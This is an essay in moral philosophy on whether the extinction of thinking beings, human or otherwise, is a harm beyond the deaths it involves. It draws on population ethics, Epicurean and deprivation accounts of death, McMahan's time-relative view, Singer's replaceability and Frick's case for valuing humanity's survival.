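# Is the Loss of Any Thinking Being a Distinct Grave Harm? The Claim and the Objections from Population Ethics

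## The claim, its three readings and the terms it needs

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Extinction is one of its hardest cases, because a catastrophe that ends a species both kills those alive and prevents anyone from living after them. Many people who work to prevent human extinction hold that the loss of any thinking being, human or not, is a grave harm, and that the end of a whole kind of such beings is a harm in addition to the deaths. Philosophers are divided over the second half of this claim. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that many of them take it for granted that human extinction would be bad and go straight to ways of avoiding it, while others ask whether it would be bad at all, and why.

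### Three readings

The claim runs together three thoughts that a person can accept or reject separately:

- **The individual reading.** The death of a thinking being harms that being.
- **The kind reading.** When a kind of thinking being dies out, the world loses something beyond the lives of its last members.
- **The all-minds reading.** When no thinking beings remain, the loss goes beyond the deaths and beyond the end of any particular kind.

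Yudkowsky (2004), a researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, stated the individual reading plainly after his brother died at nineteen: "No sentient being deserves such a thing." He donated $1,800 in his brother's memory to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked, so the idea was closely connected to his work from early on. By "sentient beings" he seems to have meant thinking beings, since he counted 150,000 of them lost every day, which is roughly the number of humans who die in a day. A count of every creature that can feel would include animals and be far higher.

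That thought isn't specific to extinction, because billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too early, even if humanity survives for a very long time. Mogensen (2023) makes this point in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* and argues that the difference is that others will outlive the dead if humanity survives. Anyone who thinks extinction is a special loss has to explain why that difference matters.

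One explanation comes from conservation. In *Duties to endangered species*, Holmes Rolston describes a species as a form of life that each individual inherits, embodies and passes on, and argues that extinction is wrong because it stops this process. Applied to thinking beings, his argument gives the kind reading. The philosopher Catia Faria rejects the general argument. She holds that what matters is how sentient individuals fare, and that in many thriving animal populations most members live briefly, suffer a great deal and die in agony. On her view, preventing extinction is therefore not a goal for its own sake.

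The kind reading and the all-minds reading differ on the extinction of the Neanderthals. If Neanderthals were thinking beings of a different kind from us, a kind ended when they died out, but thinking continued. Someone who cares about kinds will count that as a loss, while someone who cares only that there be thinking beings will count no loss beyond the deaths.

Public arguments about extinction seldom distinguish the three readings. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligent AI, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about the welfare of "minds in general", including minds that run on transistors. They call the destruction of humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right" because killing everyone who stands in the way of one's vision is villainy. This is the individual reading applied to everyone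 on Earth, although the quoted phrase sounds like the kind reading. Their other main worry, that a runaway AI would leave the galaxies it reshapes empty and lifeless, belongs to the all-minds reading. A reader could accept both points and still deny that the end of humankind, as a kind, is a further harm.

### Sapience and sentience

A *thinking* being is one with sapience, the capacity to reason, reflect on oneself and plan. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky present the two as the usual candidates for what gives a being moral status, meaning that it counts morally in its own right. They describe a common view on which many animals have some moral status because they feel, and humans have a higher one because they also think. Borderline cases are a problem for this view, since human infants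 do not meet the test for sapience and great apes may meet part of it. Some philosophers include infants by holding that it is enough to belong to a kind whose members are normally sapient, which already makes a being's kind relevant to its moral status.

Writers use the word "sentience" in several ways. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use it for any conscious experience, such as pain. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, distinguishes consciousness in general from affective consciousness, which covers only experiences that feel good or bad. He also notes that some people use the word for mere responsiveness to the senses.

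The difference matters because thinking and feeling could, at least in principle, exist separately. Chalmers imagines "philosophical Vulcans", beings who consciously perceive, think and act, and who pursue goals such as advancing science, but who never feel pleasure or pain. He judges that it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five to save one ordinary human. He argues for this by considering humans whose joys and pains are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is strange that losing the last trace of feeling should make an enormous difference to how much a being matters. If they matter much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less too, which Chalmers also finds monstrous. A critic may reply that a being without feelings has no desires, and so has no interests to respect. Chalmers answers that neuroscientists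 distinguish wanting from liking and argue that each can occur without the other.

He is much less confident about "zombies", which resemble humans as closely as possible but have no conscious experience. He would save one conscious human over five zombies. But in practice he would kill one conscious chicken to save a planet of zombies, partly because he is not certain that zombies don't matter.

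These cases are invented, and intuitions about them may be unreliable. But they show that the phrase "thinking being" leaves open whether a being must have good and bad feelings for its death to be a loss. If Chalmers is right about Vulcans, someone who measures loss only in good and bad feelings will find nothing to regret when the last Vulcan dies, even though a whole kind of thinking being is gone.

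### Going extinct and being extinct

*Going extinct* is the process by which a kind of being dies out, and *being extinct* is the lasting state in which none exist. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, illustrates the difference with two imagined people who both say that a pandemic that wiped out humanity would be bad. One is thinking only of the suffering and early deaths of about eight billion people. The other is also thinking of all the people who would never live, and may regard their absence as the worst part by far.

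This disagreement rests on a distinction between harm to someone and impersonal badness. An event harms a person if it is worse for that person than what would otherwise have happened. An outcome is impersonally worse than another if it is worse overall, whether or not it is worse for anybody. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, distinguishes from the start between ranking outcomes as better or worse overall and measuring how well a given person fares in each. The first of Torres's two people reasons that never existing cannot harm anybody, and that a state which harms nobody cannot be bad. The second can accept the premise about harm but deny that "harms nobody" implies "not bad", and much of the debate over extinction is about whether that inference holds.

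Destroying also differs from failing to create. Killing takes something from a being who exists, but when a couple decide against having children, there is no child to take anything from. A violent extinction involves both destruction and failure to create, so it is a poor test of which one someone objects to. If humanity died out because everyone freely chose to have no children, that would involve only failure to create. Anyone who thinks this would also be a disaster must object to something other than killing. Something can also be destroyed without harm to anyone, as when the last copy of a poem is burned after all its readers have died. Defenders of the kind reading may want to say that a kind of being is like the poem in some respects.

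Torres has named the main positions on extinction. Nearly everyone accepts the **consensus view** that human extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it causes suffering or involuntary early death. The positions differ on what, if anything, they add to this view.

- On the **equivalence view**, extinction is bad *only* insofar as the process of dying out is bad. If nobody suffers and nobody dies early, there is nothing to regret.
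- On the **further-loss view**, the state of being extinct is a loss beyond the suffering and deaths that bring it about.
- On the **pro-extinctionist view**, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, however bad the process.

A graph of how bad a catastrophe is against the number of people it kills shows the contrast. The curve climbs with each death. When the last person dies, it levels off on the equivalence view and jumps on the further-loss view, a pattern that Torres draws from Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. For a pro-extinctionist, the curve turns down at that point. The philosopher David Benatar, whom Mogensen quotes, holds that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people". Most people who agree with this conclusion still condemn killing as a way to reach it, so they too accept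 the consensus view. Torres also applies the pro-extinctionist label to those who want artificial or "posthuman" successors to replace *Homo sapiens*, which depends on taking "humanity" to mean only our species.

The individual reading is compatible with all of these positions. The kind reading and the all-minds reading are both further-loss views, but they differ over what the further loss is. An equivalence theorist denies both but can still take extinction very seriously, since the violent death of eight billion people would be the worst catastrophe in history by any ordinary standard.

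### Welfare numbers, population axiology and existential risk

To compare these positions exactly, philosophers give each life a welfare number, which measures how good or bad the whole life is for the one who lives it. A life worth living, meaning one whose good outweighs its bad for that person, gets a positive number. Greaves notes the usual assumption that the scale is at least cardinal, meaning that ratios between differences make sense. For example, a rise from 40 to 80 is twice as large as a rise from 40 to 60.

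A cardinal welfare scale does not fix where zero lies, just as the size of a degree does not fix where zero lies on a thermometer. This hardly matters for a fixed group of people, because adding 10 to everyone's welfare number raises every total by the same amount and leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. But when outcomes contain different numbers of people, the same shift adds 1,000 to the total for 100 people and only 100 to the total for 10, which can reverse the ranking. A theory that adds up welfare therefore needs a non-arbitrary zero point, and its defenders usually put it at the threshold where a life becomes worth living.

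A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. An outcome is an entire history, including everyone who ever lives in it, not the population at one date. Such a ranking does not by itself settle what anyone ought to do. A person may believe that an outcome would be better and also that some ways of bringing it about, such as murder, are forbidden.

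Most work in population ethics describes outcomes by welfare alone. Greaves explains that theorists who do this assume they can hold other values fixed, such as shared culture or people getting what they deserve, while they compare welfare. They do not deny that those values matter. This simplification is harmless for most problems but less so here, because the kind reading concerns a value that might not show up in anyone's welfare, and describing outcomes by welfare alone would leave that value out without argument.

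The practical side of the debate uses the broader notion of existential risk, which is a risk of extinction or of permanent loss of most of the good a civilisation could achieve. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) already covered both, defining the risk as one where an outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord speaks of the destruction of "humanity's longterm potential". The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes his explanation that the focus on humanity is not meant to exclude the value of the environment or of other animals.

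Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples of existential catastrophes in which humanity survives. A nuclear war or pandemic might permanently reduce the survivors to subsistence. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery, or extreme climate change might permanently shrink the population that the Earth can support. Greaves adds that extinction counts as a catastrophe only if it is premature, because humanity will end eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe.

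A person can therefore care a great deal about existential risk and yet deny that extinction is a special loss. Permanent tyranny would be terrible for the enormous numbers of people who live under it, so even an equivalence theorist has reason to fear it. Greaves acknowledges that the badness of premature extinction is disputed. The dispute is partly about population axiology and how much weight suffering should get against happiness. It is also about animals, since some philosophers think humans harm other species so much that an early end to humanity would be a net gain.

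### Four outcomes

A small example can test each theory on the same numbers. In it, ten people exist now. The four outcomes share the same past, so the table lists only these ten and anyone who comes after them.

| Outcome | The 10 existing people | Later lives |
|---|---|---|
| CONTINUE | lifetime welfare 80 each | 90 people at 60 each |
| CHILDLESS | lifetime welfare 80 each | none |
| KILLING | lifetime welfare 40 each | none |
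| REPLACEMENT | lifetime welfare 40 each | 90 new minds of another kind at 60 each |

Every life in the table is worth living. In CHILDLESS the ten freely decide to have no children and live out their lives as happily as they would have in CONTINUE. This is an idealisation, since a real last generation might well find its situation hard to bear, but it keeps the process of going extinct free of harm. In KILLING the ten die early and violently, and each loses half the welfare of a full life. They fare just as badly in REPLACEMENT, but 90 thinking beings of a different kind come after them. These beings can feel, and their lives go exactly as well for them as the lives of the 90 later people in CONTINUE.

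CONTINUE and CHILDLESS differ only in whether the 90 later people ever live, so a judgement between them is a judgement about being extinct, separate from any death or suffering. Humanity ends in both CHILDLESS and KILLING, but they differ in the harm to the ten. CONTINUE and REPLACEMENT contain the same number of later lives at the same level of welfare, but they differ in two respects because in REPLACEMENT the ten die early and the minds that follow are not human. Anyone who prefers CONTINUE therefore still has to say how much of that preference is due to the killing and how much to the later minds not being human. Theories of population ethics rank the four outcomes differently.

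## Why death harms the one who dies, and whether thinking adds to the harm

On the individual reading, death harms the thinking being who dies. Few people doubt this, but the Greek philosopher Epicurus did, and his argument is harder to answer than it looks. If he was right, the ten people in KILLING lose nothing by dying early, and the killing is bad for them only because it causes pain and fear. A painless overnight extinction would then be bad for nobody.

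### Epicurus's argument

"Death is nothing to us", wrote Epicurus in his *Letter to Menoeceus*, because good and evil require awareness and death takes all awareness away. While we exist, death has not come, and once it has come, we no longer exist. The letter leaves some steps unstated. A reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) supplies them, and in outline it runs:

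1. Only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only painful ones are bad in themselves.
2. Being dead is not an experience, so it is not bad in itself for the person who has died.
3. Anything else can be bad for a person only by causing her to have something that is bad in itself.
4. Being dead causes her no experiences, because she no longer exists.
5. So being dead is not bad for her at all.

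The conclusion is about being dead, not dying. An Epicurean can agree that a painful death is bad while it hurts, but must also accept that someone who dies in her sleep suffers no misfortune.

One reply is to reject the first premise. The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970), in *Death*, describes a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. If only experiences can be bad for him, he is no worse off as long as he never finds out. Nagel disagrees. He thinks learning of a betrayal makes us unhappy because being betrayed is already bad.

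The third premise is weaker still, and even someone who believes that only pleasure and pain matter can reject it. An anaesthetic before surgery is good for a patient because it prevents pain, even if it causes no pleasure. The same drug would be bad for him if it made him sleep through a joyful occasion. Things can therefore be good or bad for us because of what they prevent, and death prevents many experiences we would otherwise have had.

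An Epicurean can reply that the patient wakes up, so someone missed the occasion, whereas a dead person isn't there to miss anything. Nagel answers with a case closer to death, in which a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind, and his carers meet all his remaining wishes. We still pity him, although we don't pity infants for being in the same state. Nagel concludes that the misfortune belongs to the man he was, considered together with the life he could now be leading. Similarly, when someone dies, we can say exactly who lost something, even if we can't say where or when the loss is.

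### The deprivation account

This reply has grown into the standard view of why death is bad, the *deprivation account*. It measures the harm of a death by comparing two whole lives:

harm of a death = welfare of the life if that death had not come − welfare of the actual life

In KILLING, each of the ten has a lifetime welfare of 40 and would otherwise have had 80, so each loses 40 and together they lose 400. The difference can also be negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Her death is bad for her if she would otherwise have had 25 good years and then five bad ones, but good for her if she would have had 25 bad years and then five good ones.

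Critics ask *when* the ten are worse off. It can't be before they die, at least if nothing has yet gone wrong for them, and afterwards there is nobody to be badly off. Some philosophers choose one of these times anyway. A simpler answer is that the claim that they are worse off needs no date. The harm consists in a lifetime total of 40 being less than one of 80, which is true at all times if it is true at all.

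The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, argued that since we do not mind the ages before our birth, we have no reason to mind those after our death. Nagel replies that someone who dies at 40 could have gone on living, but nobody could have been born centuries earlier, because anyone born then would have been a different person. He isn't fully satisfied with this reply. Robert Nozick had suggested to him that we imagine people growing from spores that have lain dormant for thousands of years, so that the same person could perhaps have hatched much earlier. Even then, Nagel thinks, regret at hatching late would feel different from the dread of death, and he suspects that the deprivation account leaves something out.

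The deprivation account may also count too much as harm. My life would go better if I were a genius, yet it seems odd to say that my lack of genius harms me. Nagel compares Keats, who died in his twenties, with Tolstoy, who died at 82. Most people find only Keats's death tragic, but Tolstoy too would have had more good life if he had not died. One response is to count a lost future as a harm only if it was a realistic possibility, though Nagel is reluctant to say that a loss stops being a loss because everybody suffers it. With or without that restriction, the death of a healthy person in a catastrophe is a harm.

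### A newborn, a young adult and a dog

The deprivation account surprisingly implies that a newborn's death is the worst of all, because a newborn has nearly all of its life ahead of it. Fuller (2022), in *How bad, if at all, is death for nonhuman animals?*, discusses a doctor who can save either a premature infant or a woman of thirty, each of whom would then live a full life. Most people would save the woman, and they seem to think her death would be worse *for her* than the infant's would be for the infant.

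In *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, a 1992 manuscript, the philosopher Jeff McMahan explains this by how closely a being's mind now is tied to its mind later. The ties include remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, and keeping the same desires, beliefs and character. An adult has many such ties to herself in ten years, while a newborn has almost none to the adult it would become. McMahan counts each lost good in full only if the ties are strong, and discounts it as they weaken. He developed the idea in his book *The Ethics of Killing* as the *time-relative interest account*. The harm of death is the sum of *r* × *g* over everything lost, where *g* is a future good and *r* is the strength, from 0 to 1, of the ties to the later self who would enjoy it.

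The numbers below are invented to show how the two accounts differ. They are based on the assumptions that each good year is worth one unit to whoever lives it and that one average value of *r* is adequate for a whole future.

| Who dies | Good years lost | Average strength of ties | Harm, deprivation account | Harm, time-relative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 80 | 0.1 | 80 | 8 |
| Adult of thirty | 50 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 |
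| Dog | 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |

McMahan thinks the adult's death is the worst of these and the dog's the least bad, and the last column gives the same order. But the order of the newborn and the dog depends heavily on the figure for the newborn's ties. If that figure were 0.03 instead of 0.1, the newborn's loss would be 2.4, less than the dog's. McMahan ranks the newborn's death as worse mainly because he thinks a dog's future contains far less good than a human's.

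McMahan admits that his argument for discounting risks circularity, because it relies largely on the discount fitting what most of us already believe about infants and adults. He also offers a case that doesn't depend on those beliefs, in which a creature with only a few moments of memory, no plans and no sense of a future has one intense pleasure after another. Its future would be very pleasant, yet it is hard to care much, for its own sake, whether it goes on living. I find this case more persuasive than the comparison of infants and adults, although the creature is so unlike anything we know that our intuitions about it may be unreliable.

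The discount also creates a problem that Fuller discusses at length. Suppose a doctor can save a premature infant who will then live happily until thirty and die of the same condition. On the time-relative account, death at thirty is much worse than death now, which suggests that the doctor should let the infant die to spare her the worse death. Most people think this is absurd. Among his replies, McMahan suggests that we choose between two patients by what each has at stake now, but decide for a single patient by how her whole life goes. He also argues that it can't make sense to avoid a later death by dying sooner, since death is bad because it prevents more good. Fuller answers that it often makes sense not to form a strong attachment that is bound to end badly, and accepts that the infant should die.

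That seems unacceptable, since it makes a single day of life preferable to thirty good years. McMahan's first reply is better, although Fuller fairly objects that McMahan gives no rule for when to use each measure. A population axiology normally compares whole outcomes by lifetime welfare, and by that measure thirty good years are better than one day. The strength of someone's ties to her future can still matter for the separate question of how much she has to lose at a given moment.

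### Does thinking itself deepen the harm?

A newborn, an adult and a dog differ in many ways besides how much they think. The ability to think might make death worse in two main ways: thinking beings have plans that death would thwart, or their futures contain better things.

The philosopher Bernard Williams based the badness of death on *categorical desires*, meaning desires that give someone a reason to go on living, such as the wish to finish a book or see her children grow up. The wish to scratch an itch gives no such reason, because it would no longer matter if the itch went away. On this view thinking matters a great deal, since only a being that can imagine its future can have long-term plans. But McMahan points out that an infant who dies asleep may have no such desires, and it would be absurd if its death were bad only when it was awake. Death can also deprive adults of things they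 never wanted. Some people agree to have a child only to please a partner, and then find that being a parent matters more to them than anything else. If one of them had died before the birth, he would have lost a great good that he had not desired.

McMahan concludes that unfulfilled desires make death worse but do not explain all of its badness. It is worse to lose something one was hoping for, and worse still if one had worked towards it for years. The wish simply to go on living adds a little more. An adult can suffer all of these losses, while a newborn or a dog suffers few or none.

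Some philosophers go further and deny that death can be bad for beings without a grasp of their own future. Bradley examines several versions of this view in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*. Ruth Cigman holds that death is bad only for a being that understands it as the closing of a possible future, which implies that death is not bad for a toddler. David Velleman argues that nothing can be good in itself for a being that is unable to care about it. On his view, a cow can care about the present moment but not about its life as a whole, so it has good moments but no good life for death to cut short. Bradley replies that, if this were true, a future of constant torture would be no worse for a cow than a happy one. I think this refutes Velleman's claim about cows. But he may still be right that, if a life can be better because early struggles lead to later success, only someone who can think about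 her life as a whole can benefit in this way.

The more familiar argument is that thinking beings have better things to lose. Human lives contain knowledge, achievement and deep friendship, so many people conclude that a human loses more by dying than an animal does. Bradley is less sure. He says he can't tell whether his dog is having a better life than he is, and he warns that we have an obvious motive for ranking lives like our own higher.

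DeGrazia (2016), in *Sentient Nonpersons and the Disvalue of Death*, turns this doubt into a more general challenge. He infers from the deprivation account that death harms any sentient being whose life would be worth continuing, including many animals and those humans who are not persons (roughly, those who lack complex self-awareness). He doubts that theories of welfare can support the common belief that death ordinarily harms persons more. The most promising candidate is an objective theory, on which some things are good for a being whether or not it wants or enjoys them, but he argues that this also faces serious difficulties.

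Fuller imagines a woman and a tortoise, both thirty years old, in a sinking lifeboat that can carry only one of them to shore. If saved, the woman would live to eighty and the tortoise to eighty-five. The tortoise would therefore lose 55 good years by dying and the woman 50, so if only the number of good years counted, the tortoise should be saved. Yet most people would save the woman. Defending that choice by appeal to welfare alone requires showing that a good year contains more welfare for a human than for a tortoise, and Bradley and DeGrazia doubt that we can make this comparison.

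DeGrazia thinks that McMahan's discount provides the missing support, because persons have stronger ties to their future selves. If he is right, thinking adds to the harm of death only indirectly, because the harm depends on how strongly a mind is connected over time. That connection is a matter of degree and does not neatly separate thinking beings from the rest. An adult with very severe memory loss may have weaker ties to their future self than some animals do. Faria rejects any general ranking in favour of humans. She argues that if death is bad at all, it can be bad for other animals, and on some assumptions it may sometimes be worse for them than for us.

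Chalmers's Vulcans, who never feel pleasure or pain, raise the opposite problem for these theories. If fulfilled desires count towards welfare, a Vulcan may lose as much by dying as any of us. Anyone who holds that death gravely harms *every* thinking being has to count something like fulfilled desires towards welfare, and not only pleasure and pain.

How much a death harms someone is also different from how wrong it is to kill her. In 1992 McMahan assumed that, other things being equal, killing is more wrong the more it harms the victim. But that would make it less wrong to murder a seventy-year-old than a thirty-year-old. He had changed his position by the time of *The Ethics of Killing*. DeGrazia (2003) explains in *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence* that the book applies the time-relative account to killing animals and other beings who are not persons, while killing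 persons falls under a requirement of equal respect, however much or little each has to lose. Sapience might therefore matter more to the wrong of killing than to the harm of dying.

### Replaceability

Peter Singer drew a more radical conclusion from the difference between self-aware and merely sentient beings. A being that isn't aware of itself as existing over time can't want to go on living, so on his view it has no personal interest in doing so. As McMahan reports, Singer concludes that painlessly killing such a being does not wrong it, though it leaves the world with less happiness. But if the being's happiness counts only as part of a total, another being's happiness can make up for the loss. If a farmer painlessly kills a happy animal and breeds another that is just as happy and would not otherwise have existed, the total stays the same. Singer calls such an animal "replaceable".

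McMahan disputes the first step. Singer accepts that a conscious being has an interest in experiencing as much pleasure as possible. It can't have more pleasure unless it stays alive, so it must also have an interest in staying alive, whether or not it has thought about it. Singer's argument also implies that death can't be bad for a human infant, which he acknowledges. Bradley adds that Singer may underestimate animals. A cow that walks up a hill to eat the grass there seems to want something in its future, if only its near future.

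On McMahan's view, the creature with a few moments of memory would be close to replaceable, because its experiences are so disconnected that it hardly matters whether they happen in one life or two. A dog is less replaceable because its experiences are more connected. If a dog with ten good years ahead of it dies and a breeder produces another with the same prospects, the second dog's happiness may restore the total, but it does not compensate the first dog for the years it lost.

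Singer's argument doesn't apply to the ten people in REPLACEMENT, since they are self-aware and have plans. Each of them loses 40, and the 90 new minds' lives, however good, can't compensate them. Those lives could still make the *outcome* better, but only if adding happy beings improves the world. Replaceability depends on the same assumption, so someone who thinks that creating a happy animal adds nothing good will not accept that it makes up for a death.

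### Ending a life and not starting one

In CHILDLESS, the 90 later people never live, though each would have had a welfare of 60. We can't calculate a harm to each of them as 60 − 0 = 60, because a person who is never conceived has no welfare, which is different from having a welfare of zero. A person whose joys and sorrows exactly cancel out has a welfare of zero, while a bag of concrete has no welfare. We can do the subtraction for the ten who die early in KILLING, because each actually lived a life worth 40 and could have lived one worth 80.

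Nagel argues that a loss needs someone to suffer it. Beethoven may have regretted being childless, but his childlessness was not a misfortune for the children he never had. Nagel also believes that all of us are fortunate to have been born. The two claims are compatible because people who have been born exist to enjoy that good fortune.

McMahan draws the same line within pregnancy. He believes that each of us began to exist when our brain became able to support consciousness, partway through gestation. Before then, an abortion prevents someone from existing, much as contraception does. Afterwards, it deprives an existing being of its future. But if a drug taken at any point in pregnancy leaves a child disabled, it harms a person who will exist and will have a strong interest in being healthy. If the fetus dies instead, that later interest never arises and so can't be frustrated.

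On the deprivation account, then, KILLING does 400 units of harm and CHILDLESS does none. This does not settle whether CHILDLESS is as good as CONTINUE. Nagel leaves aside any value a life may have apart from its value to the one who lives it, and he allows that Beethoven's childlessness may have been "a sad thing for the world". To conclude that nothing is lost when the 90 never live, one also needs the premise that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. This premise is often linked to Jan Narveson's slogan that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

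## The value of a kind of thinking being, apart from its members' welfare

Even someone who agrees with Narveson that creating happy people adds nothing good may regret CHILDLESS for another reason. Perhaps humanity resembles the last copy of a poem, which is worth keeping even if its loss would harm nobody. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, turns this thought into an argument. He wants to explain why we have moral reason to ensure that humanity survives without claiming that we should create as many happy lives as possible, since he thinks that adding a happy life can be neutral. In outline, his argument runs:

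1. Humanity has final value because of its distinctive intellectual, emotional and moral capacities.
2. Anyone who responds properly to the final value of something that can last will care whether it survives, and will see some reason to help it survive.
3. So, other things being equal, we have reason to ensure that humanity survives.

*Final value* is the value a thing has for its own sake rather than for its usefulness. Frick follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard in separating it from *intrinsic* value, which depends only on what the thing is like in itself. A widow may treasure her wedding ring for its own sake, although an identical ring in a shop means nothing to her. Humanity's value could likewise depend partly on its history, or on how rare minds like ours are.

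Many people already think that natural wonders, great works of art and whole cultures are worth having for their own sakes, and Frick thinks the same of humanity. He also points to Rolston, who ascribes such value to other species. Survey evidence suggests that people apply this attitude more readily to animals than to themselves. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, studied how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States judge extinction compared with catastrophes that a species narrowly survives. More people found extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species than when asked about humans. Perhaps they see an animal species as something to conserve, but think of humanity as individuals in danger. If so, Frick is asking them to value humanity as they already value other species.

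### Why valuing something means wanting it to last

The second premise draws heavily on the work of the philosophers Samuel Scheffler and G. A. Cohen. Scheffler has argued that it is hard to make sense of someone who claims to value something but sees no reason at all to preserve it. For example, someone who says she values an old language but doesn't mind if its last speakers die without teaching it to anyone doesn't seem to value it much. He applied this idea to humanity in a 2018 book. As Fanciullo (2024) explains in *Why prevent human extinction?*, Scheffler thinks we have reason to keep the chain of generations going "under conditions conducive to human flourishing", and that at least some of our reasons do not depend on our attachment to humanity.

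Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. Suppose a museum could get a slightly better painting by burning a fine old one. Someone with Cohen's attitude would object because she values this particular painting, not merely the amount of beauty in the museum. Cohen distinguishes this from valuing something for its special relation to oneself, as when someone keeps a grandmother's chipped teapot. A review of his book *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the bias as not absolute, so a good enough replacement could still justify the exchange.

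Frick needs humanity to be more like the painting than the teapot. Humans are attached to humanity, but if that attachment were our only reason to preserve it, a fair-minded visitor from another planet would have no reason to care whether it survived.

Philosophers also disagree about what justifies the bias. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes existential, attitudinal and object-affecting justifications. He finds problems with the first two and suggests that the third can solve them. Frick's second premise looks attitudinal, since it derives a reason to protect a thing from what it is to value it. One worry is that wanting a thing to last may be part of loving it even if its lasting wouldn't make the world better. For example, parents want their children never to suffer disappointment, but a child's life may not be better without any.

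Cohen's bias is also a claim about how to treat particular valuable things, and it does not by itself rank outcomes. Mogensen sees no obstacle to building it into a ranking, for example by giving weight to how long valuable things survive. CONTINUE would then be better than CHILDLESS in one respect, even for someone who gives no weight to the welfare of the 90 later people.

### Rhinos, jazz and the timing of the end

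Humanity will end at some point, so the practical question is whether it matters when. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not. The world may be richer for having white rhinoceroses in it, but it doesn't follow that more rhinos would make it better. And if we look at the whole of history at once, a species lasting longer just means more rhinos, spread out over time. Similarly, we can be glad that jazz exists without thinking that there should be as much of it as possible.

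Frick replies that we should promote some values, such as relief from pain, where more is better. With others, we should respect and protect the things that embody them, a distinction for which he cites the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A jazz lover need not want jazz on every radio station, but she would be sorry if nobody ever played it again. Similarly, the value of humanity may give us no reason to double the population but a strong reason to prevent extinction. Mogensen counts this as a merit of the view, because most people want humanity to go on but don't want as many people as the Earth can support.

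On this reply, even if having more rhinos is no better, it doesn't follow that having rhinos for longer is no better. But the reply doesn't explain why protection should continue indefinitely. Korsgaard pointed out to Frick that we respond to a concert by savouring it, which includes letting it finish, rather than by wanting it to go on for ever. Frick accepts this and limits his claim to things such as persons, languages and species, which can survive for a long time if looked after. Lenman could reply that humanity's history is more like a very long concert than like any of these.

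Mogensen describes how lasting longer could even reduce something's value. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's film career might have been a greater achievement overall if Coppola had retired to make wine in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. If we value humanity for its achievements, a long and comfortable decline might likewise make its record worse. But someone who thinks Coppola should have stopped making films in 1980 does not think he should have died then, and Frick is asking about humanity's survival, not the quality of its achievements.

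### Does every thinking kind have this value?

Frick's first premise rests on capacities, so it should apply to any kind of being that has them. If Neanderthals could reason, love and tell right from wrong as we do, then they had final value too, and their extinction was the kind of loss Frick describes. It is less clear whether Chalmers's Vulcans have final value. They can think, and perhaps act morally, but they feel neither pleasure nor pain, so they lack much of the emotional life that Frick counts in humanity's favour.

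Mogensen describes the capacities in Frick's argument as "unique", and it matters whether uniqueness is part of what makes them valuable. If it is, the discovery of a second thinking species would make each species less valuable, just as the discovery of a second copy of a manuscript makes the first less valuable. The end of humanity would then matter less because another species lives on a distant planet, which is hard to believe. If uniqueness adds nothing, every kind with the same capacities has as strong a claim to preservation as ours.

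But this generality is also a problem for the kind reading. If humanity is valuable for its capacities, then other minds with those capacities would have everything we valued in it. In REPLACEMENT, 90 such minds might carry on reasoning, caring for one another and making art. The argument would then show only that some thinking beings should survive, which is the all-minds reading. Cohen's bias blocks this conclusion. We may love a friend for his wit and kindness without being willing to exchange him for someone wittier and kinder. Similarly, we may value humanity for capacities that others could share and still regret losing it in particular. A defender of the kind reading therefore needs both Frick's capacities, to explain why a kind is worth valuing, and Cohen's bias, to explain why a substitute would not make up for its loss.

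Frick does not think the biological survival of a species is enough either. He imagines human generations that never overlap, each disappearing with everything it made before the next appears. *Homo sapiens* survives in this case, but without history, cultural traditions or the bond between parents and children, and Frick thinks much of what is valuable about humanity is lost with them. Finneron-Burns discusses the same case in *‘Humanity’* and remarks that people often speak of humanity almost as if it were a corporate entity, separate from the individual humans who make it up.

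A simpler proposal is to value thinking itself rather than the kind of being that thinks. In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Clifton examines the idea that postponing extinction matters because it keeps rational activity going. He concludes that this idea faces more robust forms of the objections to maximising happiness. Echoing Narveson's slogan, he says we have reason to make people rational, not to make rational people. He also argues that maximising happiness cannot explain why losing a utopia would matter terribly and losing a dystopia would not, since a large dystopia may contain more happiness overall. The appeal to rational activity seems open to the same objection, because the officials and prisoners of a tyranny may reason a great deal.

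Others doubt that humanity deserves this protection. Cohen meant his bias to apply to things that are valuable on the whole, and he excluded unjust social arrangements even if they are valuable in some respect. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it "now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended". Mogensen thinks Nozick can plausibly be read as saying that we should no longer value humanity as we might value the Grand Canyon. But the victims of the Holocaust were human too, and it seems perverse to hold the crime against a group that includes them.

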